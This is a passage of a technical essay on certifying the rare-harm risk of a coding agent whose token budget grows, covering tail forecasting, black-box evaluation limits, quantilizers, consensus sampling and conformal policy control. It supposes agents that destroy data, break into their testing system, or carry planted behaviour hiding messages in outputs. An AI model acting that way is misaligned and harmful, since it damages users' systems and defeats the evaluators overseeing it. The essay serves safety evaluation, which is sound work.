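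They generated 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using two Claude models and their base models. From samples of 100 to 1,000 queries, they forecast the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast probability was within a factor of ten of the true one 72 per cent of the time, and 86 per cent of the time when they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have missed by far more than a factor of ten. Fitting a bell curve to all the scores did worse, with an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude, and underestimated the risk 72 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the straight-line fit.

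These results are good enough to warn a developer that a refusal will probably fail at scale, but not to certify that it won't. The extrapolations were wrong by a factor of ten or more in over a quarter of cases, so a certificate based on them would be of little use. The largest extrapolation was about three orders of magnitude, and the test queries came from the same source as those in the simulated deployment.

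Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, examined what happens when the forecast's assumptions fail. The forecast assumes that the line stays straight well beyond the test data and that the test contains the kinds of query that will turn out worst in use. If a dangerous kind is common enough to appear among a million queries but too rare to appear among a thousand, the line reflects only the other kinds and the forecast can be far too low. Schwarzer and Niekum measured the probability that a model's response to real user prompts marked as toxic would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models tested. In one example, chosen to illustrate a large error, it was low by a factor of about 60, even though the deployment set was only about eight times as large as the test set.

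They propose training the model so that its worst scores fall on the line. In two artificial settings, this reduced the squared error of the forecast by a factor of about 60 in a game where a model must protect a password, and about 14 in a grid with hidden traps. Such training may be worthwhile for a developer, but the firm in the example would have to retrain its agent and then repeat its tests.

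### Measuring smaller probabilities

A forecast also needs accurate probabilities for individual queries, and estimating them by repeated sampling takes a lot of compute. In most of its experiments, *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* instead computed the probability of one fixed harmful answer for each substance. This leaves out most of the risk, because a model can phrase a harmful answer in many ways.

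*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) uses importance sampling to estimate the probability that a model gives a harmful answer. The researchers alter the model's internal activity to make an unsafe version, sample answers from that version, and weight each harmful answer by how much less likely the original model is to write it. Suppose 100 of 500 answers from the unsafe version are harmful, and the original model is 2,000 times less likely to write each of them. The estimate for the original model is then 100/500 × 1/2,000, or one in 10,000. At that rate, 500 samples from the original model would have only about a 5 per cent chance of including a harmful answer.

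The method matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. Angell and colleagues also showed that testing each query once can miss many harmful responses. Llama-3.1-8B's most likely answer was harmful for 1.6 per cent of 313 harmful requests, but when they sampled 10,000 answers per request, at least one was harmful for 74 per cent of the requests. The estimated probability that Phi-4 would answer one request harmfully also depended on small changes in wording, rising from about one in a million to 19 per cent in the worst of 25 ordinary rewordings.

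Angell and colleagues then used estimates from 30 per cent of the reworded requests to predict the worst case among the other 70 per cent, and the predictions were close. This is an easier test than forecasting from 900 queries to 90,000, because the unseen set was only about twice as large as the set used for the estimates, and the random split put rewordings of the same requests in both sets. Their experiments cover single answers from models that do not reason before answering, and the method requires access to the model's weights. They describe how to extend it to conversations by multiplying together the weights calculated for each turn, but did not test this.

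A firm that cannot see the weights can instead use the method in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026), which breaks a rare event into a series of less rare ones. To estimate how often prompts cause extremely long responses, Eshra and colleagues keep the prompts with the longest responses, generate variations that produce responses at least as long, and repeat. If they keep the top tenth in each of two rounds and 30 per cent of the remaining prompts then exceed the target length, the estimate is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.3, or 0.3 per cent. They obtained estimates for GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and ten open models, with as few as 200 evaluations. But the prompts are artificial strings from a distribution designed for the purpose, and Eshra and colleagues warn that the results do not show how often the behaviour would occur in real use.

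*Toward a Principled Framework for Agent Safety Measurement* (Lin, Suri and colleagues, 2026) replaces sampling with a search for testing agents. Its program, BOA, builds a tree of what an agent might write and do over several turns, explores the branches most likely to lead to harm, and drops those below a chosen likelihood threshold. It reports the share of probability in the explored part of the tree that belongs to safe runs. The search found unsafe runs that testing only the agent's most likely run had missed. Each task had a ten-minute limit. If the search ends before covering every branch above the threshold, finding nothing unsafe does not prove that the unexplored branches are safe.

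### Longer runs are different from more queries

These methods extend a test to more queries or rarer outputs, but they do not change the amount of reasoning or the number of steps allowed per query. Let p(x, b) be the probability that the agent does harm on task x with a cap of b tokens. With enough repeated runs at 1 million tokens, the firm could estimate p(x, 1 million) for each of its test tasks and forecast the highest value among a million future tasks, but it would still know nothing about p(x, 50 million).

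If a break-in cannot be done within 1 million tokens, every score is minus infinity and no line can be fitted. Importance sampling also fails, because the original model never produces a break-in within the cap, so every weight is zero. Making more attempts at the old cap has the same limitation. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) uses 1 to 100 attempts per problem to predict how many problems a model will solve at least once in up to 1,000 attempts, but every attempt has the original length.

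To extrapolate to longer runs, the firm would need results at several caps and a reason to expect a regular curve. The best available example is AISI's finding that success on hacking tasks rises by about the same amount with each doubling of the budget. In AISI's illustration, a model succeeds 5 per cent of the time at 2 million tokens and 30 per cent at 50 million, a rise of 5.4 percentage points per doubling. An evaluator who had measured 5 per cent at 2 million and 17.5 per cent at 10 million could have predicted the 30 per cent by drawing a straight line through the two results, with the budget on a logarithmic scale. AISI says that evaluators may need such methods as long runs become more expensive.

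Such a line describes one type of task over the range that AISI measured, and no theory predicts how far it continues. It has to bend before it reaches 100 per cent, and on some software tests the curves had already levelled off at ordinary budgets. A forecast from the line also has no guaranteed probability of error, so it cannot replace a certificate.

Extrapolating harm poses a more basic problem, because the firm has seen none. A curve through zero harmful runs at 1, 2, 5 and 10 million tokens is flat, and it fits a harmless agent as well as one that needs 30 million tokens to do damage. It would be better to measure an ability that the harm depends on. Evaluators could instruct the agent to break into a copy of the testing system, record how often it succeeds at each cap, and extrapolate that curve. If the forecast for 50 million tokens were still close to zero, the firm would have some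 reason to think the agent could not do this kind of harm. If the forecast were high, the firm would know it was relying on the agent's good behaviour.

### A lower bound for testing from outputs alone

Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, asks how accurate any estimate of risk can be if it relies only on a system's outputs in tests. Imagine two models that behave identically except under some condition, which makes one of them harmful. An evaluator runs m random tests on one of the models without knowing which it is, and estimates its risk in use. Srivastava proves that for at least one of the two models, the average error of the estimate is at least

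(δL / 4) × (1 − ε)^m

- ε is the probability that the condition arises in a test.
- δ is the probability that it arises in use.
- L is the difference in average loss between cases with the condition and cases without it. It is 1 if the harmful model always does harm under the condition and never otherwise.
- m is the number of tests.

The proof compares what the evaluator would see from each model. With probability (1 − ε)^m, the condition never arises in the tests, and both models produce the same results. Their true risks differ by δL, so any estimate is at least δL/2 away from one of them. The evaluator cannot tell which model it is testing, so its estimate is off by at least δL/2 half the time. Multiplying δL/2 by this one half gives the factor of 1/4 in the formula.

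Suppose the agent destroys data whenever a program uses one old file format, which appears in one test task in 10,000 but in one real task in five. Then ε is 0.0001, δ is 0.2 and L is 1. After 3,000 tests, (1 − ε)^m is 0.74, and the bound is 0.2/4 × 0.74, or 3.7 percentage points. The firm could complete 3,000 clean runs and certify a risk of at most 0.1 per cent when the true risk in use was 20 per cent.

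A larger budget can be treated as the rare condition, which here means that a run continues past 1 million tokens. If tests are capped at 1 million tokens, the condition never arises in them, so ε is zero and (1 − ε)^m is 1 for every m. If one run in ten goes past that point in use, and the harmful agent does damage in half of those, then δ is 0.1, L is 0.5, and the bound is 1.25 percentage points, whether there are 3,000 tests or 3 billion. An evaluator who knew all these numbers could do no better than guess a risk of 2.5 per cent, halfway between the possible values of zero and 5 per cent, and would be wrong by 2.5 percentage points either way.

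The bound falls quickly once the firm tests at the larger budget. If one test run in ten goes past 1 million tokens, ε is 0.1, and after 100 tests (1 − ε)^m is about 0.00003. Finding a much rarer problem within the long runs still takes many tests. Srivastava calculates, in line with the rule of three, that an evaluator needs 2,996 tests for a 95 per cent chance of encountering a condition that arises once in a thousand.

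Srivastava also considers evaluators who choose each test based on earlier results. If the dangerous inputs are scattered at random, m chosen tests find one with probability at most mε, so choosing tests adaptively does not help in the worst case. A token cap is much easier to deal with than a hidden trigger of this kind, because the evaluator knows the condition and can create it by allowing longer runs.

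Whether the worst case is plausible depends on the harm. Srivastava constructed the models for the proof and says the bounds do not imply that typical trained models behave like them. An agent that works carefully for exactly a million tokens and then begins deleting files would be very strange unless someone had planted the behaviour. If an agent is just careless, some of that will probably show up in shorter runs. In the ForesightSafety-SAGE experiment, for example, most of the agents that became unsafe within ten turns would apparently have done so within four.

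The worst case is more realistic when the harm takes long, difficult work. Models solved some of the AISI hacking tasks only with more than 10 million tokens. At 10 million, a model that would go on to succeed had the same record of failure as one that never would. If the harmful act is breaking into the testing system, the firm's agent could likewise fail throughout testing and then succeed with a larger budget, without any hidden trigger or intention to deceive.

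Evaluators can reduce this uncertainty with tests that the bound does not take into account. If the firm worries that the agent will lose an instruction when it summarises its work, it can force a summary every 10,000 tokens instead of every 130,000. A run of 1 million tokens would then contain about 100 summaries, as many as an ordinary run of 13 million. The test is informative only if the number of summaries causes the loss, which the firm could check by comparing a few of these runs with ordinary runs of 13 million tokens.

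## Carrying a certificate over by bounding the change

The firm may be unable to afford enough tests at 50 million tokens, but it might still know how runs at that budget differ from the ones it tested. If the larger budget can make any run at most three times as likely as before, harmful runs can become at most three times as common. Some designs force a system to stay this close to its tested version, and some statistical methods correct for a change of known size.

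### Two inequalities

Let p(y) be the probability of an output y at the tested budget and p′(y) its probability at the larger one. The density ratio is w(y) = p′(y)/p(y). Let the loss L(y) be 1 if the output is harmful and 0 if not. The risk at the larger budget is the sum of p′(y) × L(y) over all outputs, which equals the sum of p(y) × w(y) × L(y). This is the average of w(y) × L(y) over outputs drawn at the tested budget.

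If w never exceeds some number W, replacing w with W in that sum can only increase it, so

new risk ≤ W × old risk

The second inequality comes from Cauchy and Schwarz, who showed that the average of a product is at most the square root of the product of the average squares. Applied to w and L, this gives

new risk ≤ √((1 + χ²) × old mean squared loss)

Here χ² is the *chi-squared divergence*, the average of (w − 1)² over the tested system's outputs. Since w averages 1 over those outputs, the average of w² is 1 + χ². If the loss is always 0 or 1, squaring it changes nothing, so the old mean squared loss equals the old risk.

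Under the firm's certificate, the old risk is at most 0.1 per cent. The table gives the resulting limits on the new risk for three values of the factor.

| Factor | First limit, if W is this factor | Second limit, if 1 + χ² is this factor |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.2% | 4.5% |
| 50 | 5% | 22% |
| 1,000 | 100% (no information) | 100% (no information) |

If W and 1 + χ² were equal, the first limit would be tighter. But W is the largest ratio for any output, while 1 + χ² is the average ratio over the new system's outputs and can be far smaller. If a larger budget raised the probability of one group of outputs from 0.01 to 10 per cent and scaled down everything else, W would be 1,000 and the first limit would be useless. But 1 + χ² would be only about 101, giving a second limit of 32 per cent. The true risk could be just over 10 per cent if every output in that group were harmful. Some methods of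 selecting answers penalise the chi-squared divergence directly.

Neither inequality reduces the confidence level, since the new limit is true whenever the old limit and the factor are both correct. But making up for a large factor takes many more test runs. To certify 0.1 per cent after a 50-fold increase, the firm would need an old limit of 0.002 per cent, which takes about 150,000 clean runs. For best-of-50, where W is at most 50, testing the finished system directly would take 3,000 tasks with 50 draws each, which is also 150,000 draws, but reviewers would have to check only the 3,000 selected outputs. The inequality is therefore most useful to a firm that already has the evidence, or that expects to keep changing its scorer, because the limit holds for every scorer.

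### When the tested system could not take the action

An action that was impossible at the tested budget has an infinite density ratio. One such action makes both W and χ² infinite, so neither inequality gives a limit. The post *when to use quantilization* explains why a better inequality would not help. If we know only the average of a hidden cost under the old behaviour, all of that cost could come from the new action, which the old behaviour never took.

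The firm can still get a limit by treating the new outputs separately. If they have a total probability of ν, and the ratio is at most W for everything else, then

new risk ≤ W × old risk + ν

In the earlier example, 300 of the firm's 3,000 test runs hit a cap that the agent could not see. Raising the cap leaves W at 1 and adds only the continuations of those runs. Even if every continued run did harm, the risk would be at most about 10.1 per cent, plus a small allowance for sampling error in the estimate that 10 per cent of runs hit the cap. The firm could lower this limit to about 1.1 per cent by letting only 1 in 100 of all runs continue past the cap and giving the other unfinished tasks to its programmers.

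### Quantilizers

Designers can also build a system so that the ratio has a known ceiling. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed one such design, the *quantilizer*. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes a quantilizer as ranking the actions in a base distribution by how well it expects them to serve its goal, then picking one at random from the top fraction q. Picking from the top tenth makes each of those actions ten times as likely as before and rules out the rest. The expected harm is therefore at most 10 times that of the base distribution, or 1/q times in general, even for kinds of harm that the designers never thought of.

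Taylor also proved that no other strategy with the same guarantee serves the goal better. The guarantee fails if a strategy makes any action more than 1/q times as likely as under the base distribution, because all the hidden cost could lie on that action. The best strategy therefore makes the top actions 1/q times as likely and drops the others, as a quantilizer does.

The firm could approximate a quantilizer by running its agent N times on copies of the program and installing a random choice from the k highest-scoring results. Each result has at most a 1/k chance of selection, so the density ratio is at most N/k. With 500 runs and a random choice from the best 50, the ratio is at most 10, and the upper limit on the probability of installing a harmful change rises from 0.1 to 1 per cent. Installing the single best of the 500 would raise it to 50 per cent. Choosing from the best 500 of 5,000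 runs would keep the limit at 1 per cent, but the firm would gain little, since the installed change would still be a typical member of the top tenth.

When a system makes many decisions in a row, the ceilings for each decision can multiply together, and MIRI notes that quantilizers do poorly in repeated games. For example, an agent might cause a disaster only if it first disables the backups and later deletes the database. If the base distribution has an independent 1-in-1,000 chance of each, the probability of disaster is one in a million. Quantilizing each decision separately with q = 0.1 could raise both chances to 1 in 100 and the probability of disaster to 1 in 10,000, a 100-fold increase instead of tenfold. If each decision does separate damage, the total expected cost still grows at most tenfold. Choosing among whole runs, as in the firm's version, avoids the problem within a run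 but not across runs whose effects combine.

The guarantee also depends on what the hidden effects can be. In *when to use quantilization*, quantilizing gives the best guarantee if hidden effects can only be harmful. If they can be enormously good as well as enormously bad, ordinary behaviour may look safe only because large benefits cancel large harms, and a quantilizer may keep the harms and lose the benefits. In that case, only copying the base distribution exactly is safe. This is less of a worry for the firm, whose certificate counts harmful runs and doesn't offset them against good ones. According to the post, replacing the ceiling with a penalty for unusual actions is also risky, because the system may still put all its probability on one action.

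### Consensus sampling

A quantilizer needs a trusted base distribution. In *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025) start from several models, knowing that some are safe but not which ones. The user chooses s, the number of models assumed to be safe, and R, the maximum number of rounds. Each round has three steps.

1. Pick one of the k models at random and draw an output from it.
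2. Compute the probability that each of the k models gives to this output.
3. Return the output with a probability equal to the average of the s smallest of these values divided by the average of all k.

If no round returns anything, the system abstains. Suppose two of three models are safe. The unsafe one writes a certain piece of code 90 per cent of the time, and the safe ones write it 0.1 and 0.08 per cent of the time. If a round produces the code, the system returns it with probability 0.09/30.06, or about 0.3 per cent.

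The resulting risk is at most R times the average risk of the s safest models. In each round, the chance of drawing and returning a given output equals the average of the s smallest probabilities that the models assign to it. That average cannot exceed the average over any s models, including the s safest. Adding up R rounds gives the factor of R.

This guarantee requires the system to abstain sometimes, and how often depends on how much the safe models overlap. The overlap of two models is the sum, over all outputs, of the smaller of their two probabilities. If two of three models are safe and overlap by 0.2, Kalai and colleagues prove that the system abstains with a probability of at most 0.9^R, where R is the number of rounds. This bound is 35 per cent for 10 rounds and 0.5 per cent for 50. But more rounds also allow more risk. If the safe models have a risk of 0.1 per cent, 50 rounds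 would allow a risk of up to 5 per cent.

Kalai and colleagues tested consensus sampling on images, using one image model as three sources. Two produced ordinary images and the third hid a credit card number in its images. Choosing a source at random would return a hidden number a third of the time. Consensus sampling returned none for 30 prompts, and abstentions fell from 37 per cent with one round to zero with four. Kalai and colleagues call this a sanity check. It was an easy case because the third source gave its own image a probability of 1 and every other image zero.

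For language models, the overlap may shrink exponentially as outputs get longer. If it fell by 1 per cent with each token, two models would overlap by about 0.004 per cent after 1,000 tokens, and the system would almost always abstain. In a variant from *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025), the system has a 50 per cent chance of returning one of the rejected outputs after the last round instead of abstaining. The proof of the R-fold limit does not cover those outputs.

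In a talk also called *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, Adam Kalai (2025) said that the method suits harms that a safe model would almost never cause, such as planting a hidden message. If a model is unsafe 5 per cent of the time, a tenfold limit helps little.

The firm could use the tested version of its agent as the trusted model and the version with the larger budget as the untrusted one, with s = 1. An output that the tested version could never produce would have a smallest probability of zero, so the system would always reject it. Quantilizers have the same restriction, since they choose only from the base distribution. A ceiling on an action's probability relative to the tested system therefore rules out new harmful actions, but also new useful ones, including any fix the firm raised the cap to obtain.

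### Weighted conformal prediction

Conformal prediction can adjust for a known change by giving more weight to calibration cases that have become more common. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) weights each calibration case by its density ratio, then adds the new case with its own weight and treats its error as infinite. The margin is the smallest error at which the cumulative weight reaches 90 per cent of the total.

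The firm's program for predicting review times had 19 calibration errors, and its unweighted margin was 29 minutes. Suppose the four largest errors, of 21, 24, 29 and 47 minutes, came from large changes and the other 15 from small ones, and that a bigger budget makes large changes three times as common relative to small ones. For a new large change, the small changes then have a total weight of 15, the four large ones 12 and the new one 3, which adds up to 30. Counting up from the smallest error, the weight reaches 27, or 90 per cent of the total, only at the largest error, so the margin is 47 minutes. If large changes became five times as common, the new case alone would have 12.5 per cent of the weight, so the calibration errors could not reach 90 per cent and the margin would be infinite.

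The proof replaces exchangeability with *weighted exchangeability*. The new error takes each place in the list with probability proportional to the weight of the case there, rather than with equal probability. The mix of inputs may change, but the outcome for any given input must keep the same distribution. In the firm's case, reviewers must take the same time as before to review the same change.

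Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 measurements of noise from aircraft wing sections, each with five inputs. They deliberately shifted the mix of inputs and averaged the results over 5,000 random splits of the data. The target coverage was 90 per cent, but ordinary conformal intervals contained the true value only 82.2 per cent of the time. Weighting by the true ratio raised coverage to 90.8 per cent, and weighting by an estimated ratio raised it to 91.0 per cent.

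Large weights reduce the effective number of cases, which is commonly estimated as the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. If 999 cases have a weight of 1 and one case has a weight of 1,000, the effective number is about four.

### Conformal policy control

Weighted conformal prediction adjusts a margin for a change that is already fixed, whereas *Conformal Policy Control* chooses how large a change to allow. A *policy* is a rule giving the probability of each action in each situation. The method starts from a safe policy whose risk is already acceptable and an untested optimised policy. It combines them by giving each action the smaller of its probability under the optimised policy and β times its probability under the safe one, then rescaling so that the probabilities add up to 1.

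For example, a safe policy might choose actions A, B and C with probabilities of 90, 9 and 1 per cent, and an optimised policy might choose them with probabilities of 10, 10 and 80 per cent. With β = 0.1, the combined policy is the same as the safe one. With β = 1, its probabilities are 50, 45 and 5 per cent, and with β = 10 it chooses each action a third of the time. In that last case, the rescaling makes C about 33 times as likely as under the safe policy, so the ratio can exceed β.

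To choose β, the method tries values from the smallest upwards. At each value it reweights the recorded losses of the safe policy to estimate the combined policy's risk, counting the next, unseen case as the worst possible loss. It keeps the last value before the estimate first exceeds the target. Counting the unseen case this way greatly restricts the weights when the target is low, as it is for rare harms. With 3,000 clean calibration runs, the firm could allow a largest weight of only about 3 for a target of 0.1 per cent, compared with about 30 for a target of 1 per cent.

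The proof replaces exchangeability with the assumptions that situations keep coming from the same distribution, that the developer can compute the policies' probabilities, and that every action possible under one policy is possible under the other. The expected loss is then at most the target plus a term for how much β would change if one calibration case were replaced. The theory builds on *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (2024), which covers *feedback covariate shift*, where the new distribution depends on the data already collected. Such a shift occurs whenever a developer uses test results to decide what to deploy next.

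In one experiment, a small language model proposed sequences of 32 symbols to score well on a test meant to resemble protein design. Without control, more than 80 per cent of its proposals soon broke the rules for a valid sequence, but with control this rate followed the chosen target. Moderate control also improved the best scores slightly, apparently because the model wasted fewer attempts, but this was at targets above 60 per cent, far higher than a firm would accept for deleted data.

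The guarantee is an average over calibration sets, so an unlucky set can still lead to a policy that is too risky. In *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning*, Guo, Prinster and colleagues (2026) aim to limit the chance of this. They estimate the risk of every policy on a finite list, using weights that account for the order in which earlier policies collected the data. They then simulate the errors in these estimates many times by multiplying each case's contribution by a random number. Each time, they record the largest error across the list. If the acceptable chance of failure is 10 per cent, the safety margin is the value that 90 per cent of these largest errors stay below. They deploy a policy only if its estimated risk plus this margin is within the target, and otherwise use a known safe one.

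Their proof applies only in the limit of unlimited data, so it does not give a certificate for any particular number of cases. It also requires every policy to give every action a fixed minimum probability, which excludes newly possible actions. Guo and colleagues tested the method on breast cancer diagnosis, stock selection and a set of safety questions that the model could decline to answer. Their method had the lowest risk of those compared on all three tasks.

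### Margins that grow with the change in plan

A car and a pedestrian react to each other, so data on how pedestrians behave around a slow car may not apply once the car speeds up. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) deals with this without a density ratio. It assumes that if the car's plan changes by at most d, the pedestrian's path changes by at most c × d, where c is a known constant.

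The car drives its current plan many times, and the method finds a margin around the predicted path that contains the pedestrian about 90 per cent of the time. Before the car switches to a new plan, the method widens the margin by c × d and checks that the new plan is still safe. The new plan depends on the margin, so the method searches for the smallest margin that is large enough for the plan that results from it.

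In a simulation with 1,000 runs per update, the pedestrian stayed within the margin at least about 90 per cent of the time throughout. When Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues recalibrated after each update but left out the extra c × d, that share fell to nearly zero in the early rounds. In a second simulation, a drone flew among five others with an initial margin of 8 metres. Based on the first data, 1.3 metres seemed enough, but the method allowed a reduction only to 3.8 metres. After five updates, the margin was about 1 metre. This simulation is weak evidence about safety, because the other drones had learned to avoid collisions and none occurred with any method tested.

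This approach can cover actions that the tested system never took, provided their effects are limited in size. Such a limit is plausible for the position of a car but not for software, where one wrong character in a command can delete a database. The constant c also depends on the length of the plan, and the coding agent may take 5,000 steps. If each step could enlarge a deviation by 10 per cent, a small initial difference could grow almost 14,000-fold over 100 steps.

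### Finding the ratio for long runs

When extra compute is used only to select among samples from the tested system, the selection rule itself gives an upper bound on the ratio. The bound doesn't have to be estimated, and it holds even for outputs that never appeared in testing.

The probability of a run that uses tools is the product of the probabilities of everything the agent writes and of every tool response. If the tools respond in the same way to the same history at both budgets, their probabilities cancel in the ratio, leaving only the probabilities of what the agent writes. *Conformal Policy Control* relies on this cancellation. A firm that can see the model's token probabilities at both budgets could therefore compute the ratio for any run it has recorded.

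But the ratios for recorded runs do not bound the ratio for all runs, and small differences at each step multiply. With a certificate of 0.1 per cent, the bound from the first inequality reaches 100 per cent, and so is useless, once W reaches 1,000. Over 5,000 steps, a relative increase of 0.14 per cent in the probability of each choice is enough to bring W to 1,000. If the agent can see its budget and plans differently from the start, the ratio could become useless long before the run passes a million tokens.

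A firm that cannot compute the ratio has to estimate it, and *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) notes that weighted methods need the ratio exactly or to a good approximation. Tibshirani and colleagues estimated it by training a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones. If the classifier gives an input a 75 per cent chance of being new, the odds are 3 to 1, and the input gets a weight of 3. One type of classifier sometimes gave an input a 100 per cent chance of being new, which made its weight infinite. They limited the probabilities to between 1 and 99 per cent, so no weight could exceed 99. This worked when each input had five variables, but they expect the ratio to be difficult to estimate when there are many.

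The firm's estimate would be least reliable for the runs that matter most. Suppose a type of run occurs once in 100,000 at the tested budget and once in 100 at the larger one, a true ratio of 1,000. There is a 97 per cent chance that none of the 3,000 old runs is of this type. A classifier would then have examples of it only from the new runs, and capping its weight at 99 would understate the ratio about tenfold. To certify a ceiling on the ratio, the firm would need enough runs at 50 million tokens to find the rare types, and it could use those same runs to count harmful outcomes directly.

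Estimating the ratio can still save money if reviewing runs costs more than generating them. The classifier needs only unreviewed runs from the larger budget, and the records of harm can come from runs already reviewed at the smaller one. This works only if runs with the same features are equally likely to be harmful at both budgets, so the features must include whatever makes long runs dangerous. If harm occurs because the agent loses an instruction after its fiftieth summary, and no run at 1 million tokens contains fifty summaries, the old reviews contain no such cases to reweight.

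## Using procedures that do not get worse with more resources

The firm could also look for a way of using extra tokens that never makes its agent worse. If such a monotone procedure existed, the agent would do at least as well with 50 million tokens as with 1 million. But a guarantee of "never worse" has to specify which resource grows, which measure of performance counts, and whether it holds on average or in every case. In the earlier example, majority voting was monotone on average, because overall accuracy rose with every increase in votes, but the error rate on a fifth of the questions climbed towards 100 per cent.

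### More training data

Researchers have studied monotonicity longest for training data. Loog, Viering and Mey (2019), in *Minimizers of the Empirical Risk and Risk Monotonicity*, call a learner *risk-monotone* at n examples if one more training example does not raise its expected risk. The expectation is an average over all possible training sets, so an unlucky extra example may still make the learner worse. The strongest form requires monotonicity for every distribution of data and every n. A weaker form requires it only beyond some sample size, so expected risk may still rise with added examples below that size.

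Several standard methods fail even the weaker form. Loog and colleagues prove that when simple linear models are fitted by least squares, or with either of two other common loss functions, then for any sample size, however large, there is a distribution on which one more example makes the model worse on average. The models are judged on the same loss that they minimise in training, so a mismatch between training and evaluation losses cannot be the cause.

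One of their examples can be adapted to the firm's program for predicting review times. Suppose every change takes an hour to review. Almost all changes have 100 lines, but one in 100,000 has 1,000 lines. The program multiplies the number of lines by a single rate, which it learns by minimising the squared error on its training examples. If it trains only on small changes, it learns a rate of 10 hours per thousand lines, which is exactly right for them. A large change affects the rate as much as 100 small ones, because the squared error weights each example by the square of its size. If one turns up among 99 examples, the rate drops to about 5.5 hours per thousand lines, and the program predicts 33 minutes for every small change.

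A bigger training set is more likely to contain one of these rare changes, so the expected squared error rises by 24 per cent as the training set grows from 1 example to 99. Beyond 99 examples, the error falls because there are enough small changes to outweigh the large one.

This does not contradict the PAC bounds, which do shrink as n grows. They are upper bounds, so the true risk can rise from 5 to 8 per cent while the bound falls from 60 to 40. *Monotonic Learning in the PAC Framework* (Li, Zhang and Li, 2025) has a section headed "PAC learning is monotone", but it proves this only for a theoretical upper bound on the risk. In its example with a million candidate rules, the bound cannot guarantee an excess error below 91 per cent with 35 examples, or below 44 per cent with 150, so the actual error could rise between those sample sizes without violating the bound.

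### Switching only after a test

A learner can avoid most of these setbacks by keeping its old model until a new one has proved better. In *Making Learners (More) Monotone*, Viering, Mey and Loog (2019) do this with a hypothesis test. Each time a batch of data arrives, the learner trains a new model on the earlier data and part of the batch. It then compares the two models on the rest of the batch and switches only if the new one is significantly better.

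If each test has a probability of at most α of wrongly approving a worse model, the probability that the learner never gets worse over n rounds is at least (1 − α)^n. For α = 5 per cent and 40 rounds, that is only 13 per cent. Raising it to 95 per cent would require an α of about 0.13 per cent. In practice, the method did far better than this guarantee. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, ordinary training made the model worse in 27 per cent of rounds, while training with the test made it worse in less than 1 per cent.

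Caution can also stop a learner from improving at all. With α at 5 per cent, the exact test that Viering and colleagues used can accept a new model only if it disagrees with the old one on at least five examples, even if the new model is right on all of them. A learner with four validation examples per round would therefore keep its first model for ever. *The Shape of Learning Curves*, a 2021 review, notes that monotone versions of learners may learn more slowly, and raises the question of whether they always must.

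Mhammedi (2020) shows in *Risk-Monotonicity in Statistical Learning* that a procedure can avoid getting worse with more data while giving up little accuracy. His algorithm wraps around any base learner and needs no separate validation data. It goes through the examples one at a time, retrains the base learner at each step, and adopts the new model only if its average loss is lower than the current model's by more than a margin that allows for chance. With high probability, the risk never rises after a short initial period. The final model's excess risk over the best achievable is at most three times the base learner's, plus a term that shrinks as data accumulate. The main practical drawback is having to retrain the model up to n times for n examples.

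Monotonicity on average was harder to establish. Mhammedi first claimed it for this algorithm, but Olivier Bousquet and his collaborators found an error in the proof. The corrected theorem allows the expected risk to rise by up to 1/t^b at step t, where the user chooses b. *The Shape of Learning Curves* reports that later work by others proved that any learner can be made monotone in its error rate.

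Some unmodified methods never get worse on average with more data, provided the data meet their assumptions. *On Learning-Curve Monotonicity for Maximum Likelihood Estimators* (Sellke and Yin, 2025) proves this for fitting a normal distribution to normally distributed data by maximum likelihood, which chooses the parameters that make the observed data most probable. If the mean is known and the variance is not, the expected KL divergence between the true and fitted distributions is 0.82 with three observations, 0.36 with four and 0.07 with ten, and each new observation reduces it by less than the one before. Loog and colleagues had shown that when the variance of a normal distribution is fitted to other data, more observations can make the fit worse at any sample size. GPT-5.2 Pro and an unreleased variant of it found all the proofs in Sellke and Yin's paper, while Sellke and Yin asked for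 extensions, checked the arguments and edited the text.

All of these results assume that the risk of a given model stays fixed while the data grow. Mhammedi relaxes the i.i.d. assumption but keeps the fixed-risk assumption, arguing that monotonicity would make little sense without it. The firm could apply the same switching rule to its token cap, keeping the cap at 1 million until a test on fresh tasks shows that 50 million is better. This would protect the firm against a bad switch, but it would first have to run the agent at 50 million tokens.

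### How best-of-N turns

With best-of-N, the firm can draw some conclusions about a large N without testing it, because every answer still comes from the tested base distribution. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) analyses how good the selected answer is when the scorer makes mistakes. The analysis covers a single prompt and uses four quantities, given here with quality measured from 0 to 1.

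- *Regret* is the average true quality of an ideal system's answers minus that of the selected answers.
- ε² is the scorer's mean squared error on answers from the base distribution.
- C, the *coverage coefficient*, measures how rare the ideal system's answers are in the base distribution. It is the average density ratio between the two, taken over the ideal system's answers. If the ideal system always gives one answer, and the base model gives it a tenth of the time, C is 10.
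- N is the number of draws.

Once N is somewhat larger than C, the regret is at most a constant times

C × ln(1/ε)/N + √(N × ε²)

The first term falls as N grows, because a larger set of draws is more likely to include a good answer. The second term rises, because selection favours answers that the scorer overrates. Best-of-N makes no answer more than N times as likely as it is in a single draw, so the scorer's mean squared error on selected answers can be up to N times its mean squared error on single draws.

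Suppose C is 10 and ε is 0.01, so the scorer is typically off by one point in a hundred. The two terms below leave out the logarithm and the constant.

| Draws | First term | Second term | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.20 | 0.07 | 0.27 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 160 | 0.06 | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.32 | 0.33 |
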